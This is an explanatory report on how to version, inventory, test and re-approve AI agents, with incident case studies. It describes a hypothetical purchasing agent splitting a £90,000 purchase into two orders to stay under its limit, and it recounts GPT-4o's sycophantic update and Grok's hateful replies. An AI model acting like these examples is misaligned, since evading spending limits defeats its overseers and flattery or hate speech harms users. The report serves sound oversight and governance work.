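# Versioning and re-approval rules for AI agents

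## What an agent version is and what an approval covers

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps using other software. For example, it might look up a record or place an order, read the result, adjust its plan, and continue until it finishes or needs a person. In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, the AI developer Anthropic counts a system as an agent when the model decides how to reach the goal instead of following a fixed script.

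Versioning means giving each state of a piece of software its own name or number, so that people know which state they are talking about and can go back to an earlier one. An ordinary program changes when a programmer edits its code, but an agent can also change when someone rewords its instructions or moves it to a newer model. Organisations that let agents spend money or write to customers therefore have to decide, at each change, what to call the new version and whether the old version's approval still covers it.

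### The parts of an agent

Wee's *Agentic AI and the Ship of Theseus* describes a purchasing agent that may place orders of up to £50,000 each with a company's approved suppliers, and that checks a live register of suppliers immediately before each order. Such an agent has six parts that someone could change separately.

| Part | What it is | In the purchasing agent, for instance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network that reads text and produces the next words or action | Reads a request, picks a supplier, works out the quantity |
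| System prompt | Standing instructions the model receives before any user's request | An instruction to order only from approved suppliers |
| Tool definitions | The name, description and input format by which the model knows a tool it can call | A register lookup, and an order form with fields for supplier, item and amount |
| Settings | Values that govern how the model runs | How randomly it picks its words, how much it may write |
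| Memory | What the agent keeps from one task for use in a later one | A note that a supplier delivered late |
| Harness | The software around the model that supplies its tools, manages what it reads and runs its loop of actions | Code that sends the lookup and hands back the answer |

The same rule can be placed in different parts of an agent. A company could write the £50,000 limit into the system prompt, where the model must read and follow it, or into the harness, where code rejects any larger order regardless of the model's output. Someone watching normal orders would see no difference.

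Writers on agents disagree about what the harness includes. Anthropic counts the instructions as part of it but lists the environment, meaning where the agent runs and the systems it can reach, as a separate component. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and puts prompts, settings and even the choice of model in the harness. Liu's United Nations University report, *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), limits the term to the layer between the model's output and its effects in the world. The finer division in the table is more practical for version records because the people who edit prompts are often not the people who maintain the software.

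These sources agree on the main point, that an agent's behaviour comes from the combination of the model and the software around it. Liu recalls an early demonstration in which GPT-3.5, now a very old model, went from 48.1% to 95.1% on a set of programming problems when developers wrapped it in a loop that let it revise its work. With the loop, it outscored the stronger GPT-4 answering in one attempt. The model itself had not changed, so a model's version number cannot serve as the agent's. Liu concludes that testing the model alone is not enough to assess a deployed agent.

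### The rules of semantic versioning

Semantic versioning is a common way to number software releases. The specification, *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, gives each release three whole numbers, written MAJOR.MINOR.PATCH. Each number increases separately, so 1.10.0 follows 1.9.0.

- A developer raises PATCH for compatible bug fixes. The specification defines a bug fix as "an internal change that fixes incorrect behavior".
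- MINOR goes up when the developer adds something that existing users can safely ignore, or marks a feature as due for removal. PATCH then returns to 0.
- MAJOR goes up for any incompatible change, however small, and the other two numbers return to 0.

Semantic Versioning defines compatibility in relation to a public API (application programming interface), the set of functions, inputs and outputs on which other programs may rely. Under its first rule, the developer must declare this API, and the other rules depend on that declaration. It can be in the code or in the documentation, but it should be "precise and comprehensive". Below version 1.0.0, anything may change at any time. Version 1.0.0 defines the public API, and later version numbers reflect how it has changed. Once a version is released, nobody may alter it, and even a tiny correction needs a new number.

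The benefit goes to the dependent, meaning the person, program or other agent that relies on the software's behaviour. In the specification's example, the program Firetruck uses a function introduced in version 3.1.0 of the Ladder package. Firetruck's developer can accept any version of Ladder from 3.1.0 up to, but not including, 4.0.0. Updates in that range should be compatible with Firetruck, although the specification advises developers to check that an upgrade works as advertised.

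### Why the rules fit agents badly

A new version of a package is compatible if the old calls still give the old results, but an agent often gives different results even when nothing has changed.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models through 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, ten times each. The tools were simulations that always returned the same answer to the same call, so any variation had to come from the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments, which are the details the model fills in when it calls a tool. The final answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Agents got the task right in 90.2% of runs where the tool sequence was steady (0.90 or above), against 61.2% elsewhere. Variation in the arguments did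 not predict failure, and Yagubyan calls it benign. That is fair for a search in which "Alice" and "alice" find the same person, but a purchasing agent's arguments include the supplier and the amount, and changing either changes the order.

The models in that experiment, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are old, and Yagubyan left their randomness at the usual level. Temperature controls how freely a model chooses among likely next words, and at temperature 0 it always takes the likeliest. This setting does not reliably make an agent's results repeatable. *WatchPoint* (2026) tested coding agents entirely at temperature 0. Two of its setups were identical until the end of the first attempt, because they differed only in a simulated user who gave feedback after a failure. Yet on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%), one setup passed the first attempt and the other failed. *On Randomness in Agentic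 Evals* (2026) found that variation over repeated runs of each setup never fell at temperature 0 and sometimes rose.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains how rounding can make a hosted model answer the same prompt differently. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A hosted model processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch depends on traffic. A different batch size can change the order of the additions, which occasionally changes which of two likely words the model picks. Customers can't see or control the batch size. Engineers who run a model on their own servers can prevent this variation with arithmetic routines that give the same result at any batch size, but very few buyers of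 agents run their own models.

An agent version therefore stands for a range of behaviour. Judging whether a new version is compatible with the old one means comparing two ranges, and a single run of each is not enough to do that.

Even if an agent's behavior were perfectly repeatable, its public interface would still be a problem, because most of what people rely on in an agent was never declared. *Prompt Versioning and Rollback* (Nowicki, 2026), a tutorial for Anthropic's agent service, describes an agent that reads support tickets and returns one line of data naming a team and a priority. Its owner adds a rule to the prompt that sends any ticket mentioning API usage or rate limits to the platform team. The output format doesn't change, but on 20 labelled tickets, the billing team's correctly routed tickets fall from four out of five to two out of five, while the other three teams stay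 at five out of five.

With only five tickets, chance could explain part of the two-ticket drop. But the old version scored four out of five again on a second run, and the drop has a clear mechanism, since the product charges by usage and customers with billing complaints therefore write about usage. Under a strict reading of semantic versioning, this is a PATCH or a MINOR change because the declared interface, one line with a team and a priority, is intact, even though the billing team relied on something that nobody had declared.

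The gap is wider because the specification's advice is to treat an update to a package's dependencies as compatible if the public interface stays the same. If an agent's only declared interface is its output format, replacing the entire model therefore counts as a PATCH or MINOR change.

Menzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics*, point out that a tool's formal description fixes the structure of a call but omits details such as units, reference frames and the range in which a method is valid. An agent that combines tools from several groups may therefore miss assumptions that the documentation leaves implicit. They suggest giving each tool a machine-readable contract that states these details. The blog post *Agent Behavioral Versioning* argues, without measurements, that removing a tool can break work that silently depended on it, and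 that adding one changes how often the agent picks the others.

A company can narrow the gap by declaring more of the agent's behaviour. For the purchasing agent, it could declare the order format, the £50,000 limit, the restriction to approved suppliers and the register check, and treat a change to any of them as incompatible. But it could hardly declare every behaviour that matters. If the agent began to split a £90,000 purchase into two orders, each order would fall within the limit, yet the finance department would still want to know. Proposals to redefine MAJOR, MINOR and PATCH for agents all have to deal with changes in undeclared behaviour.

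### Dates and plain counters

The main alternative is to name versions by date. The operating system Ubuntu 18.04, for example, came out in April 2018. Anthropic also names some agent components this way, and the name of one set of tools ends in 20260401. Developers who use dates make no promise about compatibility that they might fail to keep, but anyone who depends on the software has to find out for themselves whether an update is safe.

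Agent platforms often number versions with a simple counter. Anthropic's *Define your agent*, which documents the service covered in Nowicki's tutorial, describes an agent as a versioned configuration that bundles the model, system prompt, tools and skills (packaged instructions for particular kinds of work). The version starts at 1 and rises by one whenever an update changes anything, even the description. According to *Cortex Agent versioning*, the data company Snowflake also stores each version as a snapshot that nobody can edit, under a name such as VERSION$2. Like semantic versioning, both services forbid changes to a released version, but their version numbers don't show whether a new version is compatible with the previous one.

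A counter of this kind identifies a configuration well, but not perfectly. Anthropic lets a user override the model, prompt or tools for a single session without creating a new version, and the configuration has no field for memory. Two sessions under the same number can therefore run with different components, so careful teams also keep a release manifest, a list of the exact component versions they tested and deployed together. A company can use both the platform's counter to identify the configuration and a three-part number to record its own judgement of how much has changed.

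### What an approval is

None of these numbers means that a version has been approved. In the service Nowicki describes, anyone with an access key for the workspace can create a new version, and there is no built-in approval step, so version 7 may exist without any responsible person having looked at it.

An approval is a decision by someone accountable that an agent may do a certain job with certain powers. The decision is based on evidence about one particular configuration, such as test results for one model with one prompt and one set of tools. Those results may well hold for a similar configuration, but somebody has to argue that they do.

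An agent's powers are separate from its performance. Zhang and Zhang's *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) argues that proof of competence shows only that an agent is likely to use its authority effectively. Such proof does not show that the agent resists malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, or that a new tool stays within the limits of the old one. An agent can improve on every test and still change in ways its approver would not have accepted.

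Wee separates two reviews that companies easily confuse. A release review covers whether a change is fit to deploy, and usually compares the new version with the previous one. A mandate review covers how much commercial discretion the business wants to give the system. Different people usually carry them out. If a company does only the release review, each small change can pass while the agent drifts far from the one the business agreed to. To prevent this, Wee proposes a written record of the mandate that sets out the agent's purpose, its limits, the safeguards behind those limits, the kinds of change already anticipated, the approved version, and a named owner, usually the budget holder.

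Suppose the company puts its purchasing agent into service as version 1.0.0, the version that defines the public interface under semantic versioning. Its mandate record would look roughly like this:

| Entry | Purchasing agent, version 1.0.0 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Buying from approved suppliers |
| Limit | £50,000 for each order |
| Safeguard | A check of the live supplier register immediately before each order |
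| Owner | The budget holder |

Version 1.0.0 is now the approved baseline, and the company compares every later version with it until the owner gives a new approval. The record limits the size of each order but not total monthly spending, so the owner has also accepted uncapped monthly spending, knowingly or not. The register check matters as much as the limit, because the limit cannot keep money from going to a supplier the company has dropped. Wee describes an update that removes this check but leaves the agent's account, credentials and spending limit unchanged.

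## Listing everything that can change an agent's behaviour

The approved baseline is useful only if the company can say exactly what version 1.0.0 contained. Before any testing or numbering, someone has to list every component whose change could alter the agent's behaviour, with its exact version.

Some components come with a version number. For those that are only text or code, a team can compute a hash, a short string that a standard formula (usually SHA-256) derives from a file's contents. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a different one. A changed hash therefore proves that the file was edited, but it doesn't show whether the edit matters.

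The list has to include more than the team's own files. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) argues that most changes to an agent's behaviour start outside the team that owns it. For example, a provider may retire a model or another department may revise a policy. Song gives no count to support "most", but a team that tracks only its own edits will miss all of these outside changes.

### The model: snapshots and aliases

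The company's software sends a model name with every request. If the name is a snapshot, the provider promises that the model behind it will stay the same. If it is an alias, the provider can point it to a newer model at any time. OpenAI did this on 7 October 2026 with the alias chat-latest, which follows whatever model ChatGPT's paying users get. Google Cloud offers aliases that move to each new stable Gemini model, and presents this as an advantage because customers don't have to change their code. For a purchasing agent, these automatic updates are a drawback, because a different model could start placing orders without anyone at the company deciding to switch.

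A model's name doesn't always show whether it is an alias, which can move to a different snapshot, or a fixed snapshot. Older Claude snapshots have a date in the name, and the shorter name without the date, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, is an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, names since the 4.6 generation, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, have no date but are still snapshots.

Many developers don't pin model versions. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) scanned 692 open-source projects with an automatic checker and found that 381 of them (55%) called at least one model without fixing its version. The checker reads one file at a time, so it can wrongly flag a project that sets the version in another file. In a hand-labelled sample, 87% of its warnings about unfixed versions were correct. The share may well be lower among companies with live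 agents, since open-source projects include many prototypes.

Pinning an agent to a model snapshot doesn't prevent every change in its behaviour. Anthropic keeps a snapshot's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) fixed, but it may change the software that serves the model, including the safety classifiers that screen requests and the code that picks each word. Customers can't pin this software, and Anthropic warns that updates to it occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

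### Forced retirement

Snapshots also expire. Under Anthropic's *Model deprecations* policy, customers get at least 60 days' notice, and their requests fail after the retirement date. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers using Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it would retire the model on 30 November. That snapshot is dated 29 September 2025, so a company that pinned it at once had about 14 months of use. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but may give as little as two weeks for preview models, and it can shorten either period for safety or compliance reasons. Its GPT-5 snapshot of 7 August 2025 shuts down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. A company that pins its model should expect to replace it every year or so.

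Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, makes customers choose in advance how a deployment handles new model versions. It can move to each new default version, move only when its current version retires, or never move and stop working at retirement. Under the second option, the model changes on a date the provider picks, whether or not anyone has tested the replacement. For an agent that spends money, stopping is probably better, because staff will notice within hours that orders have stopped but may not notice for weeks that an untested model is placing them. The company then needs someone to watch the retirement dates, and Microsoft recommends a named owner for every model and a fallback that the team has already tested.

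Model shutdown dates can be hard to track. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer complained that the list of 2026 shutdowns named the alias gpt-4-turbo but not the snapshot behind it, so it was unclear whether the model itself would be shut down.

Song treats a forced migration as a release that the team records and tests like any other, even though the team has not edited any code.

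### What builders of agents report

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 people at 12 organisations who build agents for software work, and a survey of 80 more. It describes an effect it calls "change nothing, change everything", in which a team leaves its code, prompts and tools alone, but the agent starts to plan or use its tools differently after the provider updates the model. One interviewee said that "a model-version change may cause the whole system to regress or improve".

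Switching to a better model can also create work. Another interviewee had built fallbacks into the harness to make up for a weak model, and found that they held back the stronger model that replaced it. A harness that suits one model may be wrong for the next, so it makes little sense to record their versions separately.

These are recollections, mostly from people at large technology companies, and some of the shifts may have been ordinary variation between runs, which some interviewees also complained about. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months. GPT-4 is a very old model by now, but a fall that large is unlikely to be chance.

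### Settings

On many current models, the most important setting is reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. If the company doesn't set it, the provider's default applies. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues point out that defaults differ between models and can change without any edit to the company's code.

A careful team also logs what its software actually sent and received, because this can differ from the intended values on record. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), one researcher repeated another's experiment from a written protocol. The protocol specified "low" reasoning effort, but for four of the nine models, the software that sent the requests replaced it with the lowest value each model would accept, which was "none" for two of them and "minimal" for the other two. The researcher also logged the model name and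 provider returned with each call, and in one phase 56 of 5,466 calls returned neither.

Settings can also disappear. Anthropic removed temperature and two related controls from the version of its API dated 2026-10-21, and requests that include them now return an error. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues recommend always setting the temperature explicitly, but that fails with this version. The list should therefore include the API version as well as the settings.

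### Prompts, skills, tools and code

The system prompt, the skills and the context files (documents the harness gives the model, such as a purchasing policy) are all text, and they are the easiest parts to pin. Several of the builders Lyu and colleagues interviewed keep them in the same version-control system as their code. The installer in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) recomputes the hash of every prompt and agent definition it fetches and stops if one doesn't match.

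The company should keep its own copy of each prompt. OpenAI let customers store reusable prompts on its platform, but set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for that feature and told them to move the text into their own code.

Each skill needs a record of the model it was tested with. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) proposes testing each skill against model versions and blocking the release if the skill does worse on the new version.

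A tool definition is also text, but the service behind the tool may belong to someone else. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes computing a single hash over all of an agent's skills and tools, and revoking the agent's access if the hash changes. For an open-source tool, the hash covers the source code. For a closed one, it can cover only the public description (name, version and input format). If a supplier's ordering system began to read a quantity of 10 as ten boxes instead of ten units, the description, and therefore the hash, could stay the same.

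Harness code is ordinary software, so a lockfile can record its dependencies. A lockfile lists the exact version of every package a program uses, including the packages that those packages use in turn. Such a list is too long to keep by hand. Cesarano and Monperrus counted 4,664 direct dependencies in 48 open-source projects used to build AI systems, and 11,508 packages once they included indirect dependencies. Their set includes software for training models, so a purchasing agent would need far fewer.

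The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) adds permissions and approval policies to the list. Permissions are easy to forget because they are often set in another system, such as the one that manages the company's user accounts. If the purchasing agent's account gained the right to add suppliers to the register, the agent would have new powers without any change to its prompt or code.

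### Live data and memory

The company can't pin the contents of the supplier register, and it shouldn't try, because the check is meant to catch a supplier that the company dropped this morning. But it can pin how the agent reads the register, including the record format that the harness expects, and log the result of every lookup.

Agents that search a collection of documents need one more entry. The search usually depends on an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. The stored numbers, called the index, only work with the model that produced them. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that if someone updates the model without rebuilding the index, the agent keeps using the stale index without any obvious error. The record should therefore list the model and its index in the same entry.

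An agent's memory changes with every task. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* reasonably leaves it out of the hash, because otherwise every new note would cut off the agent's access. But a note that a supplier delivered late can change which supplier the agent picks, just as a line in the prompt could. Song proposes memory rules under which the agent's own conclusions may not overwrite an official rule, and each lesson it keeps has a recorded source and an expiry date. A company can pin rules like these and save dated copies of the memory's contents.

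### Graders

A grader is the program, person or model that scores the agent's work in testing. Changing the grader doesn't change the agent's behaviour, but it changes the scores people use to decide whether a new version is worse. If the company tests version 1.0.0 with one grader and version 1.1.0 with a stricter one, the newer version will look worse even if the two are identical.

Many graders are hosted models with a written marking guide, so they are subject to aliases and retirement dates, like the agent's model. When a grader's model retires, the team has to re-mark the old agent version's saved results with the new grader before comparing them with a new version's. Testing platforms can also shut down. OpenAI has made its evaluation tools, including graders, read-only and set 30 November 2026 as their shutdown date.

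### The missing lockfile

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that AI systems have no equivalent of the lockfile, for two reasons. First, the parts depend on each other in ways that nobody writes down. For instance, a prompt depends on the model formatting its answers in a certain way, and no software checks this when the model changes. Second, the provider controls the model. When it replaces the model behind a name, the customer can restore its own prompts and filters but not the model it tested them with.

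One proposal is a lockfile that pins all of an agent's parts together and states which part needs which, so that software could reject a bad combination. This is hard to do for a hosted model. The lockfile records which version the customer wants, but enforcing that takes either an independent registry that cannot alter past versions or a copy of the model on the customer's own machines, and providers usually offer neither. The suggested alternative is a negotiated contract about versions.

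At the end of 2026, customers can pin a model snapshot for a year or so. The claim that they cannot select an earlier version is therefore true only of aliases and retired models. An agent's text parts can also be versioned reliably. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes a tool that writes a lockfile for an agent's skills, and two runs produced identical files in each of ten trial set-ups. Customers still cannot keep a hosted model past its retirement date or prevent changes to the provider's serving software. A company that runs a model with downloadable weights on its own servers can keep both the model and the serving software unchanged, if it is willing to maintain the servers.

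### A manifest for the purchasing agent

The release manifest is the closest thing to a lockfile that most companies can have. Song makes it the unit of release and rollback, so the team deploys everything on the list together and, if something goes wrong, restores everything on an earlier list. Restoring only the old prompt would leave it running with a model that nobody had tested it with. The sample manifest in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) also names the version to return to and lists any permissions added since the last release.

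For the purchasing agent, the manifest could look like this, with invented entries and shortened hashes:

| Component | Entry for version 1.0.0 | Can the company pin it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback target | None; staff place orders by hand | Yes |
| Model | claude-sonnet-5-5 | Until Anthropic retires it |
| Settings | API version 2026-10-21; reasoning effort high | While the provider accepts them |
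| System prompt | sha256:4be1… | Yes |
| Skills and context files | Purchasing policy, sha256:a07c… | Yes |
| Tool definitions | Register lookup and order form, sha256:19d2… | Yes, but not the services behind them |
| Harness | Code version 7d30c1f with its lockfile; includes the £50,000 limit and the register check | Yes |
| Permissions | Read the register; place orders | Yes |
| Retrieved data | Live supplier register, record format 3 | The format only |
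| Memory | Writing rules 1.0; copy taken at release | The rules only |
| Tests and graders | Test set 1; marking guide sha256:e5f8…; grader claude-opus-5 | Yes, until the grader's model retires |

The limit and the register check are on the harness line because this company enforces them in code, so changing the model cannot weaken them.

A manifest describes what the team meant to deploy, and the team has to check separately that the running agent matches it. Song adds a second record, the run manifest, which links each task the agent carries out to the release manifest in force at the time, along with the inputs, tool responses and control decisions. This record helps when several things change at once. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a system whose answers get worse during a fortnight in which people rebuilt the search index, tightened a filter and edited the prompt. Without a record of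 the versions behind each answer, the team is unlikely to find out which change caused the decline.

### What a rollback restores

Suppose the company releases version 1.1.0 with a newer model and a reworded prompt. Nine days later, the finance department finds that the agent split a £90,000 purchase into two orders, and the team rolls back to 1.0.0.

Redeploying the old manifest restores the prompt, skills, tool definitions, settings, permissions and harness code, along with the old model if Anthropic still serves it. If Anthropic has retired the model, version 1.0.0 can't run, and the company has to buy by hand until it has tested a replacement. An agent approved on Claude Sonnet 4.5 has been unable to run on that model since 30 November. The manifest will still look complete, so someone should run the rollback target occasionally to check that it works.

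The two orders still stand because the supplier has them and may already have shipped the goods. A person has to call the supplier to ask for a cancellation, perhaps for a fee. The run manifests at least give the finance department a list of every order that version 1.1.0 placed.

Memory complicates a return to version 1.0.0. In those nine days, the newer version may have saved a note that large purchases go through faster in two parts. Version 1.0.0 would read that note and might repeat the newer version's mistake. Restoring the copy of the memory taken before the release would remove the note, but also nine days of useful ones, such as which suppliers delivered late. If every note carries the number of the version that wrote it, the team can go through the newer version's notes and keep the good ones.

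The rollback also leaves external systems as they are. The supplier register keeps its latest records, as the company wants, but if the record format changed during those nine days, the old harness may fail to read them.

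## How small edits have changed behaviour a great deal

A release manifest shows which components changed between two versions, but not how much the changes matter. People tend to judge that by the size of the edit. A reworded sentence in the prompt looks less risky than a new model, so a team short of time will test the model and release the reworded sentence untested. Three AI companies with far more testing staff than most buyers of agents have released changes that caused damage they had not foreseen, and then had to withdraw them.

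### A GPT-4o update built from separately tested parts

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell users what pleased them. It flattered them and, more seriously, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

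OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company produced such updates. Engineers trained an existing model further, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Staff often tested many small adjustments separately, combined them into one model and then evaluated that model for launch.

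The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-down usually marks a real fault, but people also reward answers that agree with them. Tests of the separate changes could easily miss the combined effect, since each change may have weakened the main signal only slightly.

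The combined model did well in testing too. Results generally looked good on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions that a model answers before release, including those on behaviour. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new model liked it, but flattery is unlikely to lower ratings or usage.

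Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these subjective doubts against good metrics and launched the model, a decision it has since called wrong. The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation is harsher. According to that summary, the model, which staff labelled HH, won the A/B test because users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that it was sycophantic, but management approved it for the sake of engagement. OpenAI says its testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, people who had used the model had doubts and managers put more trust in the metrics.

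OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. It made this small edit first because changing a prompt is much faster than replacing a model. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. According to The Decoder, the March version that the rollback restored also had problems with sycophancy.

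OpenAI expected the change to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance and explained little in its release notes about what was different. It concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to announce even subtle updates, list their known limitations, and block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the A/B results look good.

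The company expected the update to be small, but a round of training can alter the whole network. For a buyer of agents, the incident is more useful as a warning about combining changes that were tested separately. If one person tests a new prompt for the purchasing agent against version 1.0.0, and a colleague tests new memory rules against 1.0.0, nobody has tested a version 1.1.0 that contains both.

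### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model.

Anthropic set Claude Code's default reasoning effort to high when it released Opus 4.6 in February. Some users then waited so long for answers that the program seemed to have frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium, after tests showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. It explained the change in a message inside the product. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a selector so that people could raise the setting again, but most stayed on the default, and it reversed the change on 7 April. Anthropic knew from its tests that quality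 would drop slightly, but wrongly assumed that customers would accept this.

The next change went out on 26 March and contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic also caches each conversation, storing a temporary copy that makes follow-up requests cheaper. The cache expires after an hour without activity, so engineers decided to clear the old reasoning once when a user returned to a session that had been idle that long. The bug cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working but increasingly lost track of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Its requests also kept missing the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their allowances faster than expected.

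This bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a test that starts each task in a fresh session would not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. The engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause and released the fix on 10 April.

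On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which writes more than its predecessor. To shorten its output, the company added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression. While investigating complaints, engineers ran ablations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

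A 3% drop is small, although Anthropic describes the instruction's effect on intelligence as outsized. The company doesn't say how many tasks the evaluation contained, and a drop that small is hard to tell from chance without many of them. Running more evaluations also makes it more likely that one will show a drop by chance. However, the drop appeared with two models. The case is better evidence that a harmful sentence can pass weeks of testing than that one sentence can make an agent much worse.

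The three changes reached different users on different dates, so together they looked like a vague, uneven decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. At first, neither its evaluations nor its own use of the product reproduced the faults.

The company has since tightened its controls on prompt changes:

- Every change to Claude Code's system prompt now has to go through a broad set of evaluations on each model, with ablations to show what each line does.
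- New tools make prompt edits easier to review and audit, and an instruction written for one model should reach only that model.
- Any change that might make the agent less capable gets a trial period, a wider set of tests and a gradual rollout.

More of the company's staff will also use the exact version that customers have.

The three changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit other companies use to build agents, but not the API customers use to call the models directly. They could therefore have affected a purchasing agent built on the SDK but not one with its own harness, even though both agents' manifests would have listed the same model snapshot.

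### Eleven lines added to Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and its account on the social network X replies to users who tag it. On 8 July 2025, it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code upstream of the bot, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, had added outdated instructions to what the model read. The model itself was the same. xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m. the next day, 16 hours after the update.

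The page *groks instructies* reposts xAI's full statement, which lists the eleven lines of added instructions. Several would look unremarkable in any chatbot's prompt, such as those telling Grok to reply in the language of the post and to make clear when it was guessing.

xAI's engineers used ablations and other experiments to find out which lines were responsible, and identified three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and to reflect them in the reply. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led the bot to put engagement ahead of its core values in some circumstances, and to reinforce whatever views a thread already contained, including hate speech.

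A careful reviewer would probably have questioned the line about giving offence. The other two lines would be ordinary instructions for a customer service bot, but they did harm because this bot was answering extremists in public. A reviewer who didn't consider where the bot worked could easily have approved them.

The statement describes in detail the tests that xAI runs before it connects a new model to the bot, including checks of the system prompt against the range of people who use X, but it doesn't say whether anyone ran those tests on the code update. xAI deleted the added lines, then checked the repair by simulating the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies. It also added monitoring and further checks before each release.

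Unlike the unauthorised edits to Grok's prompt in February and May 2025, this one arrived through an ordinary update. But xAI's account of the cause is open to doubt, because another edit went live at almost the same time. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by 6 July xAI had told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, and attributes the outburst to that instruction. Outsiders can't check xAI's account by repeating its ablations on the bot as it was that night. On 15 July, xAI brought back a prompt allowing "politically incorrect" answers, which suggests that it did think the main cause lay elsewhere.

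The same article describes a test closer to an experiment, in which New York Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using the system prompts that xAI had published at different dates. Under the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, its answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, though they still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A few short instructions had changed many of the answers but not all, and no one could have told from the wording which ones would change.

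### An experiment on revised skills

Incidents can't show how much an ordinary edit changes an agent's behaviour. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of edits that people had already made to agent skills. They reconstructed the history of 3,159 skills in public code repositories and found 2,608 whose first and last versions differed. From these they chose revisions that added a rule naming a specific command, file or identifier, because a program can check whether an answer uses it.

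For each rule, a language model wrote a request that needed the rule without mentioning it. Models then answered the request after seeing only the skill's name and description, those plus the old text, or those plus the new text. In one case, the new version of a note-taking skill told the agent to read an index of projects, and the request was to file a note about marketing strategy in the right project folder. None of 80 answers used the index under the first two conditions, and 43 of 80 did with the new text.

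Across 16 models with downloadable weights and 300 such requests, the share of answers that followed the added rule rose by 41 percentage points, from about a quarter to about two thirds. For five closed models, including GPT-5.5, the share rose by 42 to 45 points on a smaller set of requests.

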